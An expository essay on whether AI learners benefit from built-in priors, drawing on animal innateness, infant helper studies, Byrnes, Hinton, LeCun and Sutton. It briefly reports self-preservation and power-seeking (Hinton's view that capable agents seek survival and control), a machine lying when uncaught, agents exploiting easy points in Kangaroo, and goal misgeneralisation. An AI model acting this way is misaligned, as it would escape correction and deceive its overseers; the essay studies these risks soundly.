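A pretrained model is a network that has learned from a large body of data, such as text from the internet, before its designers give it a new task. Korbak and colleagues treat it as the prior in their version of Bayes' rule. It can be a prior even though it took a lot of evidence to produce, because in Bayesian statistics the result of one stage of learning becomes the prior for the next. The delivery robot's estimate after its first morning, 0.64, served as its prior for the second in the same way.

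However, this is a prior over behaviour, not moral beliefs. If a language model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, that rate may reflect little more than how often people wrote such things in its training data. It doesn't mean the model is 10% confident that harm is right. By contrast, the distributions that van der Vaart and colleagues tested describe uncertainty about weights, and therefore about how much reward each action will bring.

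A pretrained model's effect on later behaviour depends on how the designer uses it. If it supplies only the initial weights, the optimal policy for the task is unchanged. Dymetman notes that an objective with β = 0 does not depend on the original model, so training can erase what the model had learned. If the same model also serves as the reference policy, it changes the optimal policy.

The robot that started with weights from careful couriers shows the difference. It had a 2% chance of taking the quick route at first, and training without a penalty pushed that toward 100%. If the designer penalized departures from the couriers' policy, the optimal policy would take the quick route half the time at β = 1 and 12% of the time at β = 2.

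## The argument from what animals and infants are born with

The delivery robot with the couriers' weights started work with habits it had not learned on the job. Young animals also begin life with abilities they never had to practise, and people who favour built-in priors often take animals as their model. Their argument has four steps:

1. Animals learn quickly because much of what they need is innate.
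2. What is innate includes drives and, in humans, moral dispositions.
3. Artificial learners lack these.
4. Designers should therefore build them in.

The argument conflates innate knowledge with innate drives. Innate knowledge is information about the world, such as how to tell an object from its background. An innate drive is a built-in reward or penalty, such as hunger or the pleasure of company. A robot that could recognise pedestrians from the start would have innate knowledge, but it could use that knowledge to avoid them or to hit them. A robot with a built-in penalty for hurting people, but no idea what a person looks like, would still hit several people before it learned to avoid them. Evidence that animals are born with one is therefore not evidence that they are born with the other, though some instincts need both. For example, a rat that avoids fox urine has to recognise the smell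 and dislike it.

### Knowledge in the genome

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He begins with the amount of data networks need, citing one that trained on more than 10 million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every second, without sleeping, would need about four months to get as many answers. Children must learn some other way, and many researchers suspect that they learn mainly from unlabelled experience. Zador doubts that this fully explains how they learn, because some animals have almost no time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch.

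His most striking example is deer mice, whose closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by a foster mother of another species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Natural selection favours inborn abilities when they have no drawbacks. If two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and the other needs a month to climb from 50%, the first will win out. Learning is useful when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

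The genome can't store a finished brain, however. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would need

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, the same sum gives only about 58,000 bits, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. A mammal's genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects that it is useful, because short, generic rules are more likely to suit new situations.

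The arithmetic sets an upper limit on how much the genome specifies, but we can't tell from it what the rules are about. A gigabyte could hold a good deal of knowledge about the world, or a general learning method and a long list of drives with hardly any knowledge.

Zador himself points out a weakness in comparing animals with networks. When a network trains from random weights, its "learning" must cover both what an animal learns and what evolution supplied to the animal's ancestors, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for supervised learning. Engineers can also copy every weight of a trained network into a new one, whereas a foal doesn't inherit its mother's memories. This gives the new network a head start from earlier training without anything like a genome, although researchers have also tried evolving initial weights in simulation.

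In 2019 Zador wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and argued that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. An essay in the magazine Asterisk notes that language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in both, with an architecture that owes little to the brain. But they needed vastly more words than any child hears. Zador's case is stronger as an argument about how quickly a system can learn than about what abilities it can eventually reach.

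### Networks raised like chicks

Vision allows a more direct test, because researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared networks with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each spent its first week alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one wall showed that object and the opposite wall showed an unfamiliar one, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of which were new. The chicks spent more time with the object they knew, even when the angle made it look very different.

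Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, recorded 10,000 images from an agent moving around in each version, and used them to train convolutional networks from random weights, without labels. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the network's output. They trained the classifier on 11 of the viewpoint ranges and tested it on the twelfth. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, depending on the training method, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier had labels, which the chicks never did, so these scores aren't strictly comparable to the chicks' choices. When the classifier was trained on a single viewpoint range, closer to what the chicks had seen, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance.

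Some of this success came from the architecture. Without training, a 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer network scored 76.1%, because a convolutional layout already reflects how images are organised. Built-in structure and learning could substitute for each other. Training with the best method raised the smaller network, which had started with less built-in structure, to 88.9%, but raised the larger one by only 4.2 points, to 80.3%.

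A later experiment removed the convolutional layout too, using transformers, a type of network that makes few assumptions about images. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across an animal's retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings measured in chicks and trained the transformers on up to 160,000 frames. The training rule made the network respond more similarly to frames within the same 300 milliseconds and less similarly to frames from different moments. The transformers developed three features of a newborn's visual system: early layers responded to edges, later layers responded more to shape than to colour, and each successive layer drew on a wider area of the image. None of these features appeared when the experimenters shuffled the frames.

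Pandey, Wood and Wood conclude that we need not suppose that genes play a central part in organising the visual system. This goes further than their evidence, which shows only that a brain could get its structure this way. Genes would still have to produce both the waves and a learner that treats images close together in time as related. The result also makes the meaning of "innate" less clear, since anything a chick's brain learns in the egg is in place before the chick sees the world.

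Newborns may learn from more data than they seem to. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey et al., 2023) cites estimates that biological vision learns from a new prediction error about every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, a chick would take in 10,000 images in about 17 minutes. The comparison is rough, because networks usually go over the same images many times and the field has no agreed way to compare image counts between animals and machines. The findings probably extend beyond chicks, since the paper also cites work in which networks trained on footage from young children's head cameras learned to recognise and outline objects much as people do.

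This is good evidence that a generic learner can acquire basic vision from a newborn's experience. It doesn't explain the deer mice's burrows, which are a matter of behaviour rather than perception. Chicks also have an inborn tendency to attach themselves to whatever they see early on, which makes them approach the object they grew up with. The networks learned what the object looked like without much innate knowledge, but they had no such drive to approach it, and nobody tested whether they could manage without one.

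### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes, who argued that AlphaZero's reward is not a prior, has a theory of the brain that fits this division. As the Asterisk essay explains it, the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, starts out much like a network with random weights and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards that determine what the rest of the brain learns. These rewards differ between species. Beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks, while people get rewards for food, warmth, play and company.

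On Byrnes's view, animals may be born with few facts and many drives. Zador thinks more knowledge is built into the wiring of the cortex itself, including inborn circuits that help with faces and language. The chick experiments count somewhat against Zador's claim but not against Byrnes's theory.

A fixed set of drives makes it hard to explain why someone feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, since evolution can't have wired in the concept "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. In one of his best-developed examples, a hardwired circuit triggers laughter when a baby detects a hint of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. An assessor learns which patterns of thought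 come before that signal. As the child's model of the world grows, these patterns become more abstract, until an awkward remark at dinner can set off the same response.

The delivery robot could have a crude version of this. Suppose its only built-in penalty comes from a bumper sensor that registers collisions. An assessor that learned to predict the sensor's output from the camera picture would soon react to crowds before the robot touched anyone, although the designer never defined "crowd". But it would learn to predict only collisions, not harm in general. If the robot frightened people into the road without touching them, the sensor would register nothing and the assessor would learn nothing from it.

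Some findings fit the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Other laboratories have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant or control mating. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different teaching signals to different compartments of a learning centre. The essay's author finds the theory persuasive but says its details are far from validated, and expects that testing it would require very large brain-mapping projects.

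The evidence is thinnest for kindness, the drive that matters most for an ethical prior. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes finding code that would give a machine good motives toward others as an unsolved problem. He has worked for years on an account of how such motives arise in humans, but presents it as a sketch. The account centres on two rewards. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when the friend seems to suffer. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person, and Byrnes traces pride, honesty and respect for norms to it. In his account, the same mechanism, with the rewards reversed, makes people enjoy an enemy's pain.

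### Whether infants prefer helpers

If moral dispositions were innate, infants might show them before anyone had taught them right from wrong. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

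Others have struggled to repeat this result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months with animated videos, after getting detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen infants reached for the helper, which is the half expected by chance.

ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats well-known infant studies in many laboratories at once, made a much larger attempt. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the social version, 49.3% chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an object that wasn't alive, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude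 that the preference for the helper in the hill test is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist.

In the consortium's own review, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the reason. They find it hard to say whether the problem was the idea, the particular test or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. ManyBabies had confirmed another finding, that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them, so large infant studies don't always fail to find an effect.

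Hamlin, who co-wrote that review, has since reported a positive result with a different scene and measure. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 infants a puppet bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always returned the ball and another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The average looking time was 10.1 seconds for the helpful rabbit and 6.6 seconds for the other.

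The preference was weaker in a second experiment, where the puppets were slightly less consistent. One rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other never varied. Of 48 infants, 27 looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more. One planned analysis found a preference, but others didn't. When the inconsistent act came first instead of last, the infants showed no preference. Woo and colleagues point to meta-analyses that pool many studies, including the failed replications, and still find an overall preference for helpers.

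Even a robust preference would leave gaps in the argument. An eleven-month-old has had time to learn that helpful people are pleasant to have around, so the preference needn't be innate. It also needn't be moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) points out that infants in some earlier studies may have taken helping as a sign that two characters were close, not that the helper was good. Liking helpers also doesn't imply wanting to help, since a selfish agent would benefit from staying near them. None of these experiments measured whether the infants would give up anything to spare the bear disappointment, and that willingness is closer to what the designer wants from the delivery robot.

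### What artificial learners already have

Artificial learners have some of this too. Convolutional networks have built-in knowledge about images, and a pretrained model has already learned a great deal when it starts a new task. Artificial learners can also be given drives. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 of them into a single learning framework, including versions of curiosity and of a drive for competence.

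Some of these drives can make an artificial agent resemble an animal. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, gave agents a simulated fruit fly's body and trained them with 20 kinds of intrinsic reward and no task. They then compared the agents with whole-brain recordings from real flies, in which activity reveals a spontaneous choice of movement more than 10 seconds ahead. Agents rewarded for developing a varied set of distinguishable skills were among those that compared well. Their internal activity closely matched the way the two halves of the fly's brain jointly encode an upcoming movement.

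These drives concern exploration and skill. They give the robot a reason to investigate the arcade, and curiosity might make it more inclined to go in if people there behave unpredictably. The third step of the argument is therefore most plausible for social drives, which are also the drives that nobody has a tested specification for.

### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's fixed costs

The animal evidence matters because if people's concern for one another grows out of a modest set of built-in rewards, then such a set exists, and designers might find it or something similar. Engineers don't need infants to be born kind in order to build a kind machine, just as they didn't need to copy feathers to build aeroplanes.

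Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, made the best-known proposal of this kind at a conference in August 2025, where he said developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his reasoning. Hinton expects any capable agent to adopt the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, whatever its task, and he thinks attempts to dominate such a system will fail. He chose maternal instincts because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He says most systems with the instinct would not want to remove it, because they would not want people to die.

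Hinton's example shows that care can coexist with great inequality of power, since a baby can't punish its mother or bargain with her. But that care evolved over a very long time, in animals raising their own young. The example doesn't show a programmer what to write, or how to make a machine treat eight billion unrelated adults as its children. It also puts people in the position of a baby, who has little agency. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

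Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous machine includes an "intrinsic cost", a module that training can't alter and that scores the machine's current state for something like pain or discomfort. A second module, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost, and the machine chooses actions that keep the predicted total low. The fixed module and the learned critic correspond roughly to Byrnes's steering subsystem and Thought Assessors, and the Asterisk essay notes that LeCun's and Byrnes's overall pictures have much in common. Keeping the intrinsic cost module fixed stops the machine from unlearning its drives, but it also preserves any mistakes in them, and the critic may still predict badly in new situations.

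Byrnes's notes contain some of the most detailed objections to copying human drives, although he works on that approach himself. He thinks a very powerful machine with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin, because its only goal would be for people to feel good. Approval Reward would push against that, since most people would object. But he admits the effects of Approval Reward are harder to predict, and the effects of the two together harder still.

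Another difficulty is deciding whose welfare counts. People seem to have inborn cues for recognising each other, such as faces, voices and ways of walking. These cues reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but many cases in between are disputed. A machine with slightly different cues might ignore people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes is also unsure whether human decency survives a large imbalance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a machine far more capable than the people around it might never find getting caught plausible. But he also notes that people can take pride in how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom will catch them, so the desire for approval may not always depend on the risk of exposure. For now, he recommends studying human social instincts closely but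 not copying them wholesale, since they also include bloodlust and the pursuit of status.

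## Do built-in priors make training faster?

If innate abilities spare young animals some practice, a built-in prior should do the same for an artificial learner. Several experiments suggest that it does, but they measure practice differently, and some leave out the practice used to make the prior.

### What counts as faster

Researchers usually mean that a learner with the prior reaches a set score after less experience than the same learner without it. Let N₀ be the experience the learner needs without the prior, N₁ the experience it needs with the prior, and C the experience spent on making the prior. Ignoring the cost of the prior, the claim is

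N₁ < N₀

If k tasks share the prior, the claim with the cost included is

N₁ + C/k < N₀

Suppose the delivery robot needs 10,000 trips to learn a new town from scratch, but only 2,000 if it starts with weights from earlier training that took 40,000 trips. The prior makes each town five times faster to learn, but the company needs five towns to make up for the 40,000 earlier trips. If those trips took place in a simulator, they may have cost the company almost nothing, and it could reasonably ignore them.

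The result also depends on which score is set as the target. A prior can help a learner at first and hold it back later, so that it reaches a low score sooner but a high score later or never. With an ethical prior, the designer may intend this. A ban on the arcade keeps the robot from averaging more than 6 points per trip, so it will never reach a set score of 8, even though the ban is working as intended.

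### How a prior saves experience

A prior can reduce the number of possibilities a learner has to try. The robot that had to make ten correct left-or-right turns, choosing each at random, succeeded about once in 1,024 attempts. If a prior gives it an 80% chance of choosing correctly at each turn, it will succeed about once in nine attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

A prior can also make a rare reward more frequent. Suppose the designer adds a small reward for each correct turn, and the robot returns to the depot after its first mistake. The robot then learns the right direction at one more turn from each failed trip, so it makes at most ten failed trips before it reaches the customer.

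Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved how much a designer's rough guesses can reduce the experience an agent needs. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. In the worst case, an agent that explores this way must visit every state.

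In their version, the designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state s, and a factor β of at least 1, such that the true value is never more than βṼ(s). The algorithm gives smaller bonuses where the guesses are low, and it never lets its estimate for a state exceed βṼ(s). Each action therefore has a ceiling:

ceiling(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of βṼ(s′) over the possible next states s′

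If the ceiling is below what the agent could earn from s by acting well, the agent drops the action after a number of tries at most proportional to (βṼₘₐₓ/Δ)², where Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest guess and Δ is the difference between the ceiling and what the agent could earn. The agent also stops visiting any state it can reach only through such actions.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a fork where the northern route is worth 6 points, and the designer guessed that the southern district is worth 2. With β = 1.5, the ceiling for going south is 3, so the robot soon stops going there and never has to map the southern streets. With β = 3, the ceiling is 6, so the robot can no longer use the guess to rule out the southern route.

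The theorem limits the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses over T attempts by not acting perfectly from the start. Leaving out logarithms and a term that grows only slowly with T, the limit is proportional to

H × β × Ṽₘₐₓ × √(S × A × T)

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, A is the number of actions, and S is the number of states that the guesses do not rule out. Without guesses, S would be the total number of states. Dividing by T gives the average loss per attempt, which is proportional to √(S/T). So if the guesses rule out half the states in a maze and nothing else changes, the agent needs half as many attempts to guarantee the same average loss.

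Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in three small simulated mazes, and it learned faster than ordinary UCBVI in all of them. The advantage was large when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor and half the maze led nowhere. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where even an uninformed agent could explore in only one direction. The experimenters made the algorithm's guesses by distorting the true values, so these tests show how much good guesses help, but not whether a designer could supply them.

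### Video games without familiar cues

Experimenters can test how much players' existing knowledge helps them by redrawing a game so that the knowledge no longer applies. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or the shortest solution. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

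| What the experimenters changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hid which surfaces players could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
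| All of these visual cues disappeared | 20 | 40 |

Familiar objects helped people guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 did. More general assumptions, such as that anything that stands out is worth investigating, mattered even more. In the hardest version, so many players gave up that the experimenters raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes presumably leaves out those who quit, so it probably understates the difficulty.

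Dubey and colleagues also trained an agent with a curiosity reward on a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for the agents of the time. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. The agent needed about 4 million either way. In other versions, the agent slowed down only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that similar patterns mean similar things.

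That last result is the study's most direct evidence about artificial learners, because the agent learned about half as fast when one of its built-in assumptions stopped holding. The results for people show that they rely heavily on prior knowledge, but they don't show that a designer could build the same knowledge into a network. Even without recognisable objects, the agent needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. Much of people's advantage must come from other knowledge, such as how gravity works, or from a better way of learning.

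### Priors added to artificial learners

Some of the clearest evidence that a designer can add a useful prior comes from work with a toy car in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses simple physics simulators as priors for networks that predict how a machine will move. It places the prior on the networks' predictions because knowledge about the world is hard to express as a prior on their weights.

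They first draw plausible values for unknown quantities, such as a pendulum's mass and length, and run the simulator with each set. They add a smooth random correction to every prediction to allow for effects the simulator leaves out. They then train a group of networks to fit the real measurements while staying close to this range of predictions. As with other priors, the simulator's influence fades as measurements accumulate.

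In one experiment, a car had to reverse into a parking space at speed, which involves drifting. The simulator used as a prior treated the car roughly as a bicycle and did not model drifting. With this prior, the car needed about half as many practice runs to learn the manoeuvre, both in a more detailed simulation and with real hardware. By the tenth run the real car parked almost perfectly, while a car without the prior was still driving away from the space. Each run lasted 100 actions, or a little over three seconds. The simulator already existed, so the prior took little work to make, but the count of practice runs excludes the simulated driving that trained the policy between runs.

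A prior can also help without containing any facts about the world. The Bayesian agents that van der Vaart and colleagues trained explore by drawing a set of weights from their current probability distribution and acting for a while as if those weights were correct. If the prior makes useful weights too improbable, the agent will rarely try the behaviour they produce. The Laplace and fitted priors earned higher rewards than the usual normal distribution on simplified Atari games that were not used in the fitting, even though the other settings had been tuned for the normal distribution. The fitted prior used only 11 numbers per layer.

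Changing the prior made little difference to agents that used the single most probable set of weights instead of sampling weights from the distribution. This suggests that better priors helped mainly by improving exploration. But those simpler agents were still slightly ahead in several games, so a better prior made the Bayesian method more competitive but not the fastest.

#### Evolved starting points

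Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tried to imitate what evolution does for a newborn animal. In each generation, they briefly trained copies of many networks and scored the results. The best networks passed on their original weights, with some random changes, but not what they had learned. Selection therefore favoured starting weights that trained well, whether or not they performed well before training.

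The networks had to learn which properties belong to which things, for example that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still performed poorly before training. But with ordinary training, they reached the target accuracy after 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

This is a tenfold reduction in training passes, excluding those used during evolution. Each generation included 100 passes, so even a single line of descent used 400,000. Each new network needs 1,449 fewer passes, so it would take about 276 new networks to offset that single line, and many more to offset the whole population. The networks also evolved on the same task they were later tested on, unlike animals.

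The tenfold speed-up is little evidence about learning from reward, because it comes only from a task that supplied the right answers. Midler and Vazquez also evolved other networks to balance a pole for reward. These kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 steps, no better than untrained networks, although their choices partly resembled those of successful networks.

The journal eLife judged *Evolution imposes an inductive bias* "useful" and its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked for a comparison in which networks alternate between brief training and random changes, without any selection, because it is otherwise hard to know how much of the benefit comes from evolution. The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery of ES-MAML and thought the results might depend heavily on settings such as the amount of training per generation. This reviewer also suggested that evolution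 may simply have taught the networks to represent every item differently, which would make the later task easier.

#### Rules and ready-made skills

Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, used built-in advice about how to play games. They trained small, separate policies, called options, for skills such as climbing or fetching air, and wrote logical rules for choosing among them. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, one rule selects the option for fetching air when oxygen runs low. A new network first trained alongside this system, then trained alone with ordinary reward.

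In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen, but punching enemies at the bottom earns easy points. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, stayed in a corner punching, and none reached the second floor. They averaged 14,592 points, while the agents with the prior finished with 131,842. In Donkey Kong the scores were 4,536 and 216,793, although the higher figure varied greatly between runs.

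Ye and colleagues report final scores, not the time taken to reach a set score. For any score that the ordinary agents never reached, N₀ is unknown, and may be infinite if they would have stayed in the corner forever. The prior also required a lot of training. The listed setting is 40 million steps for each skill and each agent, so the three Donkey Kong skills alone would have taken 120 million. The scores show that the prior helped agents escape a trap, but they don't establish that it reduced the total experience needed.

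### When the prior is wrong

A prior can slow learning when it is wrong. In another version of their game, Dubey and colleagues gave the objects misleading appearances. Enemies and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. People took 6.1 minutes to finish, compared with 4.3 minutes when the objects were plain blocks that gave no hint. They died 13.7 times on average, compared with 11.1 with the plain blocks.

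People soon notice that the ice cream is killing them, which limits the damage from a wrong prior. A learner that gets no feedback until the end can fare much worse. If a prior makes the delivery robot choose correctly only 20% of the time at each of its ten turns, the robot will succeed about once in 9.8 million attempts, compared with once in 1,024 without a prior. The equally strong correct prior made success only about 110 times more likely.

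Some mistaken priors keep a learner from finding the evidence that would correct them. When Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a game with a robot and a princess, the players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm has a similar weakness. If the southern district is really worth 10 points but the designer's ceiling for it is 3, the robot will stop going there before it learns the true value.

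A designer can reduce this risk by building uncertainty into the prior, as Treven and colleagues did with their random correction. On a simulated pendulum, a version without the correction made worse predictions once there was plenty of data, because the simple simulator left out effects such as friction.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to building in knowledge comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Computing power becomes exponentially cheaper. Over slightly longer than a typical research project, much more of it becomes available, and general methods overtake the ones with built-in knowledge. Most researchers, however, work as if computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of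 the few ways to improve a system.

One of Sutton's examples is chess, where the methods that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use people's understanding of the game. Sutton also thinks the contents of minds, including apparently simple ideas about space, objects and symmetry, are too complex to write down, so designers should build in only methods for discovering them. On this view, a prior may reduce N₁ and still not be worth building in, because experience becomes easier to obtain and the assumptions that helped at first may later limit how good the system can get.

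The game of Go shows that a learner can do better without a prior taken from experts, who pass on their mistakes along with their skill. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from games between people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described as starting from a blank slate, learned only by playing against itself and became the stronger player. This is a comparison of final strength, so it leaves open whether human games would have helped a beginner improve faster.

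In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) replies that AlphaGo Zero was far from a blank slate. Its programmers built in the rules, the structure of the board, and a search procedure that examines possible moves and countermoves. They also used convolutional layers suited to Go and a sampling method that exploited the board's symmetry under rotation and reflection. They left that sampling out of the chess version because turning a chessboard changes what the position means. Marcus concludes that the system illustrates the power of building in the right things.

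Marcus also points out that DeepMind's earlier Atari system, the deep Q-network, had no built-in rules, search or game-specific symmetries. If that system couldn't master Go, the additional structure must explain part of AlphaGo's success. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried the deep Q-network on Go and failed, but he offers no evidence of such a test, so the comparison is a plausible guess.

Part of the dispute between Sutton and Marcus is about what to call search, which Sutton counts as a general method and Marcus counts as innate machinery. The rules and symmetries of Go are a harder case for Sutton, because they are specific knowledge and they helped AlphaGo Zero. Unlike the habits of human players, they are also exactly true and will never hold the system back. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence against building in expert opinion but only weak evidence against building in facts.

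Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, argues instead that because standard training starts with random weights and general-purpose learning, its success can't show that this approach works better than innate structure. A fair test would also train networks whose starting point had evolved. Midler and Vazquez's experiment is a small step toward such a test.

#### The scale of the evidence

Sutton's evidence comes from champion-level systems with large amounts of computing power. Go is especially well suited to learning from scratch because its rules provide a perfect simulator, so a program can play as many games as its hardware allows. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* cites a later reinforcement learning study as further support. The study found that general techniques for stabilising networks improved performance more than techniques designed specifically for learning from reward.

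The experiments in favour of priors were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues used mazes simple enough to store in a table, and Midler and Vazquez ran everything on a laptop. Ye and colleagues trained each agent for 40 million steps on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Treven and colleagues used a real car that learned from seconds of driving per run. Marcus ran no experiments and relied on DeepMind's published descriptions.

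Treven and colleagues' results also suggest that the advantage shrinks as the number of measurements grows. When they compared methods for predicting how various machines and biological systems behave, the simulator prior was most useful with few measurements. With many, the best of the other methods did about as well. This fits Sutton's argument, although cheaper computing doesn't lower the cost of taking real measurements.

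## Do built-in priors improve generalisation?

An agent generalises if what it learned in training still works in situations that training did not include. To generalise, an agent that learns from reward has to keep its skill in new conditions and use that skill for the goal its designer intended.

A delivery robot that moves to a new town could fail in two ways. It could lose its skill, getting stuck on unfamiliar kerbs and never arriving anywhere. It could also keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, driving smoothly to the wrong house every time. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation.

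### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose the robot judges whether a street is safe from three yes-or-no facts: whether the street has a roof, whether it is daytime and whether it is market day. These facts have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the robot learns the right answer for seven combinations, two rules still fit, one giving "safe" for the eighth and the other "unsafe". If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, the robot can only guess the eighth answer.

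This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a general version. If all rules are equally likely and each case has k possible answers, any algorithm has a (k − 1)/k probability of being wrong on each unseen case, however much data it has.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) applies the theorem to rules with seven yes-or-no inputs. Every learner's error rate on unseen cases, averaged over all such rules, is 0.5. A learner that prefers simple rules has a much lower error rate when the true rule is simple, offset by a higher one when the true rule is complicated. Simplicity is measured here by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the rule. Nearly all possible rules are close to the maximum complexity.

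A preference for simplicity therefore helps only if real problems are much simpler than random rules. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that they are, and that the biases of neural networks suit the structure real problems share. Designers cannot avoid bias in any case, because even a network with nothing deliberately built in has the biases of its architecture and training algorithm.

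### Two goals that earn the same reward

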